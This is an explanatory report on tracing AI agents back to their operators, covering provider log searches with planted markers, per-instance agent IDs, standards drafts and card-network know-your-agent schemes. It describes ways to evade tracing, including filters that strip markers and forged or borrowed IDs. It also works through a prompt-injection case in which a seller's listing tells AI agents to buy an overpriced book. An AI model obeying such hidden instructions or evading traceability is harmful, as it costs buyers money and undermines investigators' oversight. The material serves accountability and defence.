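A detection rate of 96% or 97% is not enough to identify the guilty session. At the looser web setting, the provider would also have about a thousand innocent sessions to consider, and even the stricter settings leave twenty or more. The paper acknowledges this and describes the output as a ranked list of candidates for people to review, much like the alerts that security software produces.

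If the agent is still answering, the investigator could shorten the list with a second round, using newly drawn markers and a new time window. If the two rounds were independent and each had a false-match rate of 0.2%, one innocent account in 250,000 would match both times. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because an account whose ordinary work resembles the markers could easily match twice.

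Some of these figures may also differ on real traffic. In the web and hacking experiments, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to work with, and there was no comparison at equal lengths. The web experiment scored single pages, but a browsing agent may read dozens in one session, which gives it more chances to match by accident. The hacking results come from small samples: the looser detection rate is 27 sessions out of 28, and the false-match rates come from 150 sessions, where one extra match adds 0.7 percentage points. But much of a real provider's traffic might be code or office work that looks nothing like the markers, which would reduce false matches.

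An exact-text search seems to require a manageable amount of computing, which depends on the number of sessions active in the window rather than the size of the whole log. In a benchmark on 2,000 to 13,000 web documents, search time rose in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the text as tokens, the numbered word fragments that models process, was about twice as fast as searching letter by letter. A provider can also divide the work among many machines. Searching by meaning takes more computing because a classifier has to score every session in the window, but providers already run similar lightweight classifiers on live traffic for safety.

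An operator who wants to avoid tracing can have software alter incoming text before the model reads it, which easily defeats exact-text markers. Chocron and colleagues argue that meaning-based markers are harder to remove because the agent needs the information that carries them. For example, a scam agent will be worse at scamming if it can't tell whether its victim is angry or frightened.

The experiments support this argument only in part. General rewording hardly affected detection on web pages and lowered it in conversations from 96% to 83%. But when the filter knew the full list of possible markers, detection in conversations fell to 19% at the looser setting. Such a filter also made the agent perform much worse in some tests. With six or seven markers on the page, it cut the share of hacking puzzles solved from 39% to 17% and from 31% to 9%. With five markers, however, the agent solved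 slightly more puzzles with the filter than without it, which the authors attribute to the small sample. They also acknowledge that they measured many of the losses in performance and in detection at different settings, so it is not yet known how much performance an agent loses for a given amount of evasion.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The agent may never have read the marker, its software may have dropped the marker before it reached the model, or the provider may already have deleted the log. The protocol assumes that providers keep the text of each call, with its time, session and account, for a limited period. An investigator who needs a week to get authorisation could miss that period. A search by meaning may leave even less time if it relies on the model's internal data, which the provider would store only briefly.

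The protocol doesn't cover agents whose operators run a downloadable model on their own hardware. Chocron and colleagues argue that this gap is tolerable because even criminals prefer hosted models, which are more capable and easier to set up. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, and a lone operator who used two companies' models to break into several Mexican government bodies.

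Those cases show that serious attackers use hosted models, but they are little evidence of how many don't, because misuse of a hosted model leaves records with a provider and is therefore more likely to be discovered. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then did the work on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model. Attackers can also run downloadable models on their own machines, and they have more reason to, since doing so leaves no records with a model provider.

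The agent usually has to remain active as well, because it must read the marker after the investigation has started. Hugging Face would have had to leave the intruders in its systems to find their owner, when the sensible course was to expel them immediately. Its log of the attack contained thousands of events, so it might instead have been able to give the providers unusual strings that the agents had already read, along with the times they read them.

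It is uncertain whether that would have led to OpenAI. The protocol searches calls that a provider has logged under a customer's account, but these agents were part of OpenAI's internal tests. The request would have worked only if OpenAI kept comparable logs of those tests and thought to search them.

### Who may ask and who has to answer

The investigator doesn't know which provider to ask, so the scheme works best if all the large ones take part. Operators who expect trouble could move to one that doesn't. MJ Rathbun's operator used several providers, and a search of only some of them might have found the agent's calls one day and missed them the next.

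Chocron and colleagues also assume that the provider searches honestly and doesn't tell the operator about the request. This is reasonable when the operator is an ordinary customer. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI was both provider and operator, so it would have been looking for evidence of its own failure, and keeping the request from the operator would have been impossible. OpenAI did name itself the day after it made the connection to Hugging Face, but its month of silence towards Services Australia is a reason not to rely on it always doing so.

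Even a correct match identifies only an account. The account may belong to a company that passes on calls for thousands of customers, which would then have to search its own records. It may also belong to a victim of theft. The agents in July used strangers' access keys, and if someone steals the key to a model account, the provider's log will show the rightful owner's details.

A tool that identifies the account holder behind a conversation can be abused. A company could use it to find out which critic or journalist had sent a research agent to its website. The proposal would therefore restrict requests to authorised bodies, which could include the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. The provider would check who was asking, limit the number of requests, and log them for auditors. It would also review each match through its abuse or legal process before acting.

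The paper leaves the number of required markers to the provider and the investigator, who should consider how much harm a false match would do. A looser setting may be enough if the only consequence is a warning email. Before the provider suspends an account or gives a name to the police, someone there would have to read the candidate sessions to find the right one. At the strictest conversation setting in the example, each search would mean opening about twenty innocent customers' private conversations.

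## A proposal to give every running agent an ID

The log search that Chocron and colleagues propose begins after a complaint, when nobody knows which provider to ask. In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed giving each agent an ID as soon as it starts running. The agent would show the ID to each service it used, so the service's records would already identify it if something went wrong. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that plane's accidents and repairs, as well as information about every plane of its type.

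### Why the ID belongs to one running copy

In this proposal, each instance of an agent has its own ID. A chat session with ChatGPT is one instance, and a second session in another window is a separate one.

An ID for the model would be too broad, because its information would have to hold for everyone who uses the model, whatever they typed. It could include safety test results, but it couldn't distinguish the shopping assistant that frightened a seller from thousands of well-behaved copies. An ID for the user's account would also be too broad. If a buyer ran a shopping assistant and a travel assistant from one account, a marketplace that blocked the account because of the shopping assistant would block the travel assistant too.

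Chan and colleagues define an agent's boundary by what can affect its behaviour. An instance's history shapes what it does next, but another instance's actions don't affect it unless the two exchange messages or change something they share, such as a bank account. A past malfunction is therefore mainly a reason to distrust the instance that malfunctioned. That reasoning is weaker when the fault lies in the model itself or in standing instructions that all copies share, so an ID can also include information about the whole system.

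Each ID has a unique string, called the identifier, and a set of attributes. The simplest identifier joins a code for the system to a code for the instance, as in the made-up example shop-assistant-3:8841. The attributes could include past incidents, test results, the agent's standing instructions and the other agents it has created. Their scope can vary, so an incident list might cover one instance, everything one user has run, or every incident involving hospitals and a single version of GPT-4.

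The proposed first version of the ID would include only three attributes. One is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a system's abilities, tests and risks. The others are a database of the system's known incidents and the IDs of any parent and child agents. The ID would include the user's identity only when the stakes are high, for example when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure.

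The parent and child links matter when one agent creates many others. Suppose a user has an agent run a personalised influence campaign, and the agent creates a separate sub-agent for each target. Each target sees only one persistent correspondent, but an investigator who follows the links can see that the same agent created them all.

Services, users and other agents would receive the ID along with the agent's messages, and auditors or regulators could get it later from stored records. Different recipients could see different parts of it. A marketplace might learn whether the agent's standing instructions contain a jailbreak without reading them, and only a government authority might see the user's name. According to the paper, such limits probably would not hold completely, because anyone who obtains a name can pass it on.

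The ID also has to reach the person the agent harms. Chan and colleagues want a bank that carries out an agent's payment to show the ID to the recipient, and a social media company to put it behind an icon beside the agent's post. In the shopping example, the software firm would have to pass on the model provider's ID, and the marketplace would have to show it to the seller. If either company failed, the seller would again see only an account name.

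### Altered, forged and borrowed IDs

Suppose the assistant sends the marketplace its ID along with an offer for a book. An attacker who controls part of the network might try to alter the ID in transit, perhaps by deleting a fraud report. TLS, the encryption that browsers use for secure websites, already prevents this because it lets the receiving computer detect any change.

A scammer could instead write a new ID and name a well-known model provider as its author. The provider's signature guards against this, as long as a trusted third party confirms which public key belongs to the provider.

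A scammer who copies the assistant's genuine ID and sends it with another agent's messages is harder to stop, because the ID is unchanged and its signature still passes. The defence is to tie the ID to each message, and C2PA, a standard for recording where photos and other media came from, offers a model. Software computes a short fingerprint of the content and signs it together with the claims about its origin. If the scammer moved the ID to a different message, the fingerprint wouldn't match. In a long conversation, each signed record could also refer to the one before it, so that nobody could remove a message from the middle without being detected.

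An attacker could resend an old message with its matching ID, so a working system would also need to include the time and intended recipient in the signed record. It would also need to handle cases where the software firm's program edits the model's output before sending it, because the model provider's signature would no longer match the message.

An ID that passes all of these checks can still contain false information. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. An ID that linked to the card could have been genuine while describing an older model. An empty incident list can also mislead, since it may mean only that nobody filed a report. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits to catch errors, but they leave aside how a reader should decide which authors to trust.

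### Tracing a scam call

In the paper's scam example, a user's agent creates sub-agents to make fraudulent phone calls, possibly through several model providers. When a victim complains, investigators can trace the calls back through the records.

| Who holds the record | What it contains | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The time of the call and the number | The phone company |
| Phone company | The call record, with the sub-agent's ID | The model provider named in the ID |
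| Sub-agent's provider | The log of the session, and the ID of the agent that created it | The original agent's provider |
| Original agent's provider | That agent's log and the user's account | The operator, who is also the user in this case |

The links would also help the police connect complaints. Two victims may have spoken to different sub-agents at different providers, and their cases would look unrelated until somebody noticed that both IDs led to the same original agent.

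Chan and colleagues concede that the IDs might only save time here, since network addresses could lead investigators to the same user. But a slower investigation could fail, because the model provider may have deleted its logs by then.

A missing ID leaves a gap in the chain. Suppose the original agent creates three callers and one of them has no ID. If the phone company connects that caller anyway, complaints from its victims lead to a call record without an ID. The police might still solve the case by tracing the other two callers back to the original agent, whose log should show that it created a third.

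A missing ID does more damage in the middle of a chain of agents. Suppose the original agent creates a coordinator, which then creates the callers. If the coordinator has no ID, the police can't follow the IDs from any caller back to the original agent. They would have only the accounts that paid for the callers, and a scammer may have stolen those or opened them in false names.

The phone company could refuse to connect agents without IDs, as the paper suggests, but a caller could still get through with a valid ID that lists no parent. When the parent runs at another company, the caller's provider sees only that a customer has started a session. It learns about the parent only if the customer's software reports it, and a scammer has good reason to leave that out.

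### Copied, combined and home-run agents

Even an honest provider has to decide when an agent has become a new instance. Chan and colleagues make tentative suggestions for the common cases.

| What happens | Suggested ID | Links |
|---|---|---|
| A user reloads a saved session | The old ID, because earlier incidents still help to explain the agent's behaviour | No new link needed |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues both versions | A separate ID for each version | Both link to the earlier session |
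| Software combines several instances into one | A new ID for the combination | It links to the originals, which may still be running |
| A customer fine-tunes the model, meaning trains it further on new data | A new system code | It links to the original system |

Regenerated answers make it harder for a service to penalise bad behaviour. Suppose a marketplace blocks the shopping assistant for threatening a seller, and the buyer goes back to the point just before the threat and asks for a different reply. The new version has a new ID and has never threatened anyone, although it shares nearly all its history with the version that did. A marketplace that follows the links between IDs could be more cautious with the new version. The proposal does not specify how much of one branch's record should count against another.

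A user can also avoid the link by copying the text of an old session into a new one by hand. A provider could look for similarities between a customer's sessions, but the proposal describes this as invasive and possibly suitable only for high-stakes uses.

Providers can't always tell when their models are being combined with others. A program on the user's computer might send each question to two companies' models and merge the answers, and each company would see an ordinary session. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, used models from several providers to generate its text, while its operator controlled the machine that held its memory and instructions. An ID from any one provider would have described only part of the agent.

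If the model also runs on the user's own computer, there is no provider to issue an ID. Services that insisted on IDs would lock such users out or push them towards a commercial provider. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing these users IDs through a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates automatically. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls the web address. An ID service with such limited checks would not stop one person from collecting many IDs.

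### The case for starting small

An attacker's agent might send spam or break into computers under someone else's ID, putting an innocent person under suspicion. That person might lack the money or expertise to show that the system had failed. The proposal therefore advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive. Everyone who can see an ID should also be able to find out if it has been compromised.

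People could also lend their IDs. The risk to the lender's record would discourage this, but the owner of a trusted agent could still buy something and pass it on to someone else, as an adult might buy alcohol for a teenager. IDs could let services track an agent across the web, much as cookies let them track a person. People who object to this tracking might have little choice but to accept it if agents with IDs came to deal mainly with one another. A later section considers whether an agent can be traceable without exposing its user.

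An operator gains little from an ID that no service reads, so Chan and colleagues expect the pressure to adopt IDs to come from outside. A government could require banks to obtain an agent's ID before the agent makes a large transfer. A website could limit requests from agents without IDs, or let agents with IDs skip CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to keep out bots. Chan and colleagues note that web encryption became normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers and search engines promoted it.

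These incentives work only if the service can recognise an agent. In 2024 agents struggled with ordinary web pages, so the authors expected many to use plugins, special software connections where a service could ask for an ID. The agents Loosemore describes work inside a customer's own browser and don't need such a connection. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues also noted that a service dealing with both agents and conventional programs can't reasonably demand an agent ID from all software.

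The 2024 paper recommends limited experiments rather than universal IDs, although its framework could cover any agent. The experiments would take place in settings where agents can have a large effect, such as financial transactions and contact with real people. Even there, agents without IDs could still use the service under the paper's proposal, perhaps at a reduced rate. This would protect legitimate users who can't get an ID, but it causes a problem in the scam example. A phone company that only slowed down unidentified callers would still connect some of them to victims, and those calls would leave no ID to trace.

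### Connecting the agent to a legal person

An ID may identify an agent without identifying a person or company that a victim could sue. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, assigns that separate task to identity binding.

Ordinary logins do some of this already, because a service can attribute an agent's actions to the account it uses. But some services have only a pseudonym for the account holder, and agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable login. Logins also don't identify others who accept some responsibility for an agent, such as an insurer or a manager who reviews its work. The proposed system is meant to include them too, since the person linked to an agent may not be fully responsible for everything it does.

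If the agent's messages carried the name as hidden data or a watermark, recipients might be able to read it, but attackers might be able to remove it. A trusted intermediary could hold the name instead, much as internet providers hold customers' details until criminal investigators request them. The paper predicts that digital platforms will be the first to adopt IDs. Customers of a freelance marketplace may want to know that a real person is accountable for an agent's work, and the marketplace wants to keep out people with many fake accounts.

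Identity binding in this form is still a research proposal. The paper leaves open who could ask an intermediary for a name, on what grounds, and which actions to link. Linking every mouse click is probably infeasible, and linking groups of actions might work better. According to the paper, binding isn't appropriate for every use of an agent, because the loss of anonymity can endanger people and deter whistleblowers.

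### What experts and standards bodies have agreed

Experts now broadly support the principle that agents should be traceable, but much of the technical work is still in draft. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out the principle. It was published in July after an international meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents lists "traceable identity" as the second of ten principles. The aim is to trace each action to an agent, the person it was acting for and the permission it had. Agents should have unique identifiers, along with credentials that cover defined permissions, expire after a limited time and can't be passed on by the agent.

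The companion report also divides up the work. Model developers would announce important changes, such as fine-tuning, so others could renew their checks. Operators would manage the credentials day to day. Cloud companies would tie each credential to the computing environment where the agent runs, so a thief couldn't use it elsewhere. Google Cloud already does this, which gives some protection against a borrowed ID.

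Short-lived sub-agents fit less well into the 2024 scheme. Software may create and delete them so quickly that permanent credentials are impractical, and Bengio and colleagues point to temporary ones instead. An agent that exists for a few seconds also has no time to build up a useful incident history, so the most valuable part of its ID would be the link to its parent.

The Singapore Consensus is not binding. Its contributors describe it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, not a policy document, and say the practices behind the ten principles vary considerably in maturity.

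The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. According to Bengio and colleagues, NIST's cybersecurity centre has said that the benefits of widespread agents depend on understanding how identification and authorisation apply to them. NIST staff began a blog series on the subject in August with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and continued it in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The posts are staff guidance and don't set a standard.

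Engineers are working on the technical details at the IETF, the internet standards organisation, where anyone can submit a draft. A working group may then adopt the draft, which means that the group will develop it, though it may still change or fail. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that discussion in a working group doesn't amount to acceptance as a standard. (OAuth is the system that lets an app reach someone's calendar without their password.)

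One proposal, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program that does a job. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by the people who drafted AIMS, argues that existing standards already work and only need fitting together: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." AIMS was then a personal draft. By December, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) listed it as part of a working group's business, alongside competing proposals, including two unrelated ones both named AAuth.

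A separate effort, AUDIT, concerns the chain from a user's request to an agent's action. Today's logs and permission systems each capture part of this chain, but there is no common way to connect the parts across organisations, according to Kühlewind (2026) in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. AUDIT would connect them through a shared format for audit records and some extra data that travels with each request. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF in May, describes how investigators could reconstruct the whole chain even if the delegation changed along the way. In the scam example, such records could supply the missing link between a caller and its parent if every company involved kept them.

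The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session in July, but AUDIT got one at the IETF meeting in San Francisco in November. It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, the IETF's name for an initial discussion of a topic. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to debate the scope and charter of the work. The discussion Flanagan describes, about the distinction between software and instances, took place at the same meeting, two years after Chan and colleagues had based their proposal on that distinction.

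*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell et al., 2026), a draft with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes something closer to an agent ID. Each agent would have an identifier that is never reassigned, and the company hosting the agent would sign a statement naming it. A service that already trusted the host could then accept an agent it had never dealt with. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, and it covers only agents that act on their own behalf, leaving access on behalf of a user to other standards. A phone company that received such an identifier would learn which agent was calling and who hosted it, but not who had told it to call.

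## Know-your-agent checks in payment networks

Visa and Mastercard already approve shopping agents and give merchants a way to recognise them, while most of the IETF's agent identifiers are still drafts. Visa launched its scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025, and Mastercard's is called Agent Pay.

Suppose a buyer asks the shopping assistant from the earlier examples to buy a second-hand chemistry textbook. The buyer lets it spend up to $60 at one online bookshop, where many sellers list their copies.

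### How an agent joins

The software firm behind a shopping agent first needs a card network's approval. According to Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants that also covers the Visa and American Express schemes, the networks check that an agent confirms who the buyer is and gets explicit permission before it buys anything. The agent must also follow privacy rules, record accurately what the buyer asked for, and pay with substitute card numbers. If the agent passes, the network adds it to a registry, and merchants can look up the public key for its signatures. Visa vets each agent before giving it a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

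These schemes seem to approve an agent as a product rather than approving each running copy. In Mastercard's example of a request from ChatGPT, the signature matches a key that OpenAI publishes for the service, and Mastercard tells merchants to store the key's identifier as the agent's identifier. If one customer's assistant causes trouble, a merchant can't identify that customer from the key and needs the buyer's identity or a session number.

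### How a signed request prevents copying

The assistant now opens the bookshop's website. Shops have often tried to recognise automated visitors by their network address, which is weak evidence, or by the label a browser sends with each request, which anybody can copy.

Web Bot Auth, a wider effort covering automated web traffic, instead adds a digital signature to each request. The IETF set up a working group for it in October 2025, and its backers include Google, Amazon's cloud business and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Web Bot Auth and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol both build on an existing standard called HTTP Message Signatures.

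The assistant's software signs the address of the page it wants, along with some information about the signature itself.

| Part of the request | What it is | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The result of combining the agent's private key with the rest of the signed data | Writing new requests in the agent's name |
| Website and page | The address the agent is visiting | Sending a copy to another shop or page |
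| Creation and expiry times | Two timestamps, at most eight minutes apart | Sending a copy later |
| One-time value (a "nonce") | A string that the agent never uses again | Sending a second copy before the first expires |

Suppose the assistant signs a request at 10:00 that expires at 10:05, and somebody records it. If they send the copy to the bookshop at 10:02, the shop blocks it because it has already seen the one-time value. By 10:06 the copy has expired. Changing the expiry time to 10:30 doesn't help, because the signature would no longer match.

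The time limit also lets the shop delete each one-time value after eight minutes, since any later copy will have expired. A shop with several servers has to share the list of values among them, or a server that didn't receive the original could accept a copy.

These protections depend on the merchant's settings. The sample requests in Mastercard's guide, including the one from ChatGPT, are valid for an hour. A merchant that applied the eight-minute rule would reject them. Accepting them would require storing their one-time values for the whole hour.

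To check a signature, the shop rebuilds the string that the agent should have signed and uses the agent's public key to test the signature against it, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains. Many shops use a content delivery network, a company whose servers sit between the shop and its visitors, and can leave the check to that company. Shops that do this need no new code, according to Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework*.

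Visa tells merchants that the check ensures a request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The signature establishes the first two, but the third depends on how carefully Visa vetted the source.

An agent can also sign its requests without a card network's approval. ChatGPT uses a general Web Bot Auth label and a key that OpenAI publishes at an OpenAI web address, so its signature shows only that the request came from ChatGPT. Visa and Mastercard have their own labels and key directories, so a signature that uses them also shows that the network has approved the agent. Visa has one label for browsing and another for paying, and a shop can require the paying label at checkout.

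### The buyer, the permission and the card

In Mastercard's examples, the signature on a request covers the page's address but not what the agent enters into a form there. The agent therefore also sends signed data about the buyer and the card. It gives this data the same one-time value as the request and signs both with the same key, so an attacker can't attach the data to a different request.

The data about the buyer includes an identity token, a short statement issued and signed by Visa or Mastercard. According to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, the shop should check who issued the token, whether it has expired and, where relevant, whether the issuer meant it for that shop. The shop can then find the buyer's account and credit their loyalty points, but it still doesn't know what the buyer agreed to.

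Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to fill that gap, and released it in March 2026. It links the buyer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase in a record that nobody can alter without being detected. For the textbook, the buyer's permission could specify the bookshop, the $60 cap and a deadline. Each company involved sees only the parts of the record it needs.

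Verifiable Intent is still at version 0.1. When Mastercard released it, the company had not yet built it into Agent Pay, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*. Shops that support agents only at Mastercard's basic level don't have to do anything with it.

The agent pays with a payment token, a substitute number in the same format as a card number, so it fits the shop's existing checkout form. The shop's payment processor exchanges the token with the network for the real card details. A token can be limited to a single use, one merchant, an amount or a period, which makes it much less useful to a thief than a card number. Agents are not allowed to pay with a card that the buyer has saved at the shop, because the buyer's bank could not then tell that an agent was paying.

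The signed payment data also contains a fingerprint of the card details that the assistant meant to enter. The shop computes its own fingerprint from the details it received through its form. If the two differ, perhaps because a malicious script changed the form, the shop should decline the payment.

Mastercard recommends that the shop then keep a record of the agent's key identifier, the buyer's identifier, the one-time value and what the buyer asked for. Its sample record also includes the buyer's name, address and email, the agent's searches and the pages it opened. Such a record would be useful in a dispute, but it also gives the shop a detailed file on the buyer.

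### Three purchases under a $60 cap

The bookshop has one copy of the textbook for $25 and a new edition for $75. A dishonest seller offers another copy for $58 and has hidden instructions in the listing for any AI agent to ignore cheaper copies and buy this one. Mastercard warns merchants that attackers can place such prompt injections in product descriptions, reviews, advertisements and images.

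| Check | $25 copy | $75 copy | $58 copy, after the hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has approved the agent | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The signature is valid, current and new to the shop | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The identity token names the buyer | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The card details match the signed fingerprint | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The purchase is the right book, at the right shop, for $60 or less | Pass | Fail | Pass |
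| Result | Paid | Refused | Paid |

The $75 purchase fails only if somebody other than the assistant enforces the cap, because a hijacked assistant can ignore a cap that exists only in its own instructions. The network could enforce it if the token carries the limit, or the shop could if it has received the buyer's permission in a form it can check. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* includes a test of whether a shop's system rejects purchases outside the buyer's instructions, but only for shops with the most advanced setup.

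The cap's protection also depends on whether it applies to each purchase or to the total. With a reusable token and a limit of $60 per purchase, the hijacked assistant could buy ten copies separately at $58 each and spend $580.

The $58 purchase passes every identity check because the attacker did not have to impersonate anyone. The assistant is still the firm's approved software, using the right key for the right buyer. A $30 cap would have stopped the purchase, but the buyer may not have known what the book usually costs, and not knowing is a good reason to use an agent.

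### Can limits make up for what identity misses?

In *Intent, Not Identity*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Reyzelman (2026) argues that the identity layer now being built for agents will identify an agent but won't establish whether to let it in. The $58 textbook illustrates this problem.

Loosemore had offered a reply two months earlier, proposing that a service check who sent a request and what the person allowed, and also set its own limits on the action. These include a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. The limits also protect a service when an agent presents no identity.

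The cap keeps the loss on the textbook below $60. The buyer can see the $58 purchase on the receipt but probably won't learn about the $25 copy. If the buyer finds out anyway, a refund could undo most of the harm. A request for confirmation might have prevented the purchase, but buying a $58 book under a $60 cap is neither unusual nor irreversible, so the shop would have little reason to ask. It could ask before every purchase, but then the buyer would lose much of the convenience of having an agent.

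According to a diagram in Loosemore's briefing, a well-behaved agent stays within its permission and a hijacked one won't. This is too optimistic, since an attacker who knows the usual spending caps can choose a price below them.

Loosemore's reply is still a good one for ordinary shopping, where a cap keeps losses small and the buyer can return most goods. It is weaker when a single permitted action can do lasting damage. If a hijacked agent sends the buyer's medical records to a stranger, the buyer gets a receipt only after the disclosure, which can't be undone. Loosemore treats the payment schemes as evidence that the approach can work, but doesn't yet know whether it will work for benefits, health, housing and complaints.

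### Who bears the loss

A buyer who notices the $58 purchase can ask their bank to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. Mastercard tells merchants that it and Visa apply their existing chargeback rules to purchases by agents. Merchants can't require customers to give up their right to dispute these purchases.

Under those rules, the merchant usually bears the loss. According to Chargeflow, a company that sells help with payment disputes, the merchant pays unless it wins the dispute or authentication has moved liability for fraud to the bank that issued the card. Worldpay, a large payment processor, confirms in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that no shift of liability exists yet for agent purchases. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for card payments, has set up a task force on agents, whose work may eventually lead to new rules.

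Authentication is particularly difficult with agents. Online shops often use 3-D Secure, in which the bank asks the cardholder to confirm a payment, for example with a code. An agent can't complete the standard version for the cardholder, so Mastercard advises shops to skip this step for approved agents, or to expect it to fail and accept the payment anyway. A shop that follows this advice may have to bear a fraud loss that would otherwise have passed to the bank. A newer version of 3-D Secure lets the cardholder confirm separately in a banking app, but banks are still introducing it.

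To defend itself in a dispute, the shop has to show that the agent stayed within the authority the buyer gave it. Chargeflow argues that a buyer who sets up an agent hasn't thereby approved everything it buys, so the shop must prove consent for each order.

The recommended evidence would be of little use in the case of the hijacked assistant. Mastercard expects some disputes over "rogue agent fraud", meaning purchases by a malicious or compromised agent, and suggests checking the signature and the agent's certification. Both would be valid here. A Verifiable Intent record would show that the buyer had authorised a purchase like this one, so it would help the shop in a dispute with the buyer, though neither had done anything wrong. The shop's log might show that the assistant opened the dishonest listing. But to find out whether the hidden text changed the assistant's choice, an investigator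 would probably need the model provider's log.

The current rules assume that a person decided to make the purchase, as the dispute company Chargebacks911 argues in The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Chargebacks911 and Chargeflow both sell services to merchants worried about disputes, so they have an interest in stressing the problem. But Mastercard also tells merchants that the industry increasingly regards the existing rules as inadequate for agents, and that the networks are working on new ones.

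American Express has gone further than the other two networks by promising to cover eligible cardholders for losses caused by a registered agent's error. An assistant that orders the wrong edition has clearly made such an error, but a hijacking may be harder to classify.

### How to stop an agent

The buyer, the shop and the card network can all stop an agent, but some of their options affect many more people than others.

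| Who acts | What they can do | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Withdraw permission, for example in the American Express app | That buyer |
| Card network or bank | Cancel the payment token | That buyer, until a new token arrives |
| Shop | Refuse requests signed with the agent's key | All the agent's customers, at that shop |
| Card network | Remove the agent or its key from the registry | All the agent's customers, at every shop that checks |

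Mastercard's guides for merchants explain how an agent joins the registry, but not why the network would remove one, how long removal would take or whether the firm behind the agent could appeal. Removal might not take effect everywhere at once, because merchants can store an agent's public key and keep using it until it expires. The payments vendor Eco says Mastercard hasn't published a full commitment on how quickly it can cancel a token.

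Cancelling the token is the proportionate response to the hijacked assistant. Removing the key would cut off all the firm's other customers because one seller hid instructions in a listing. The bookshop should ban that seller. But if the same trick works on every copy of the assistant, the network would have good reason to suspend the product until the firm fixes it.

### What the three payment companies agreed in September

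On 10 September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced that they had begun work on a shared know-your-agent framework. Ant International runs Alipay+, which connects merchants to more than 50 digital wallets and banking apps. Ant International (2026) and its partners set out three areas of work in the announcement.

| Area | What the companies want to share |
|---|---|
| Traceability | A link from each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business |
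| Certification | Common requirements for an agent's security and behaviour |
| Monitoring | Continuous checks that use identity and transaction data |

Each network keeps its own verification process and makes its own decisions. Ant's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, told CNBC that an agent registered with Ant would not need to register again with Visa or Mastercard, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. Both statements can be true only if registering once saves the software firm some work but each network can still reject the firm's agent.

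The announcement says the companies "will now explore" common principles through BuildFin.ai, a platform that Singapore's financial regulator convenes. It gives no launch date and doesn't describe any shared system in operation. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) likewise describes an initiative to develop common standards.

A link to a cardholder instead of an operator would meet the traceability goal. A victim might then be able to find the buyer but not the firm whose software failed. The announcement also doesn't mention a shared list of agents that networks have removed, so an agent expelled by Visa might continue to work with Mastercard.

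A network could also restrict an agent with a poor record. Ant's payment protocol includes an Agent Trust Rating, which controls how much an agent may do by itself, according to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*. Ant has not published its rating method, so a firm with a low rating might find it hard to contest.

### How widely the schemes are used

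Agents are already making real purchases through these schemes. Mastercard reports live transactions in several markets, including Thailand and Latin America. Visa has more than 50 partners in an Asia-Pacific programme that lets card issuers test payments by agents. In 2025 Mastercard planned to enable all its US cardholders for Agent Pay by that year's holiday season, though a bank can enable a card whose owner never uses an agent. This information does not include how many purchases agents make or how many end in fraud or a dispute.

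Mastercard also cites Adobe's figure that AI traffic to US retail sites grew by 4,700% in the year to July 2025. Loosemore explains that the growth started from a tiny base and came mostly from people following links from AI services while researching products. Those visits were less likely than others to end in a purchase.

Many agents will remain outside the schemes. Mastercard does not expect network credentials from OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun, or from other agents that people run themselves. It advises shops to apply the usual card checks, including 3-D Secure, rather than block these agents just because they lack credentials. If the buyer completes 3-D Secure, the shop could be better protected against a fraud loss than with an approved agent. Some websites want to keep such agents out altogether, and Amazon went to court to do so.

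## Amazon against Perplexity: may a website shut out an agent?

Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves and wants to be able to refuse them. It sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet web browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled that Amazon would probably fail to prove that Perplexity had broken computer-crime law. No federal appeals court had previously considered whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms, according to Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

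### The demand and the lawsuit

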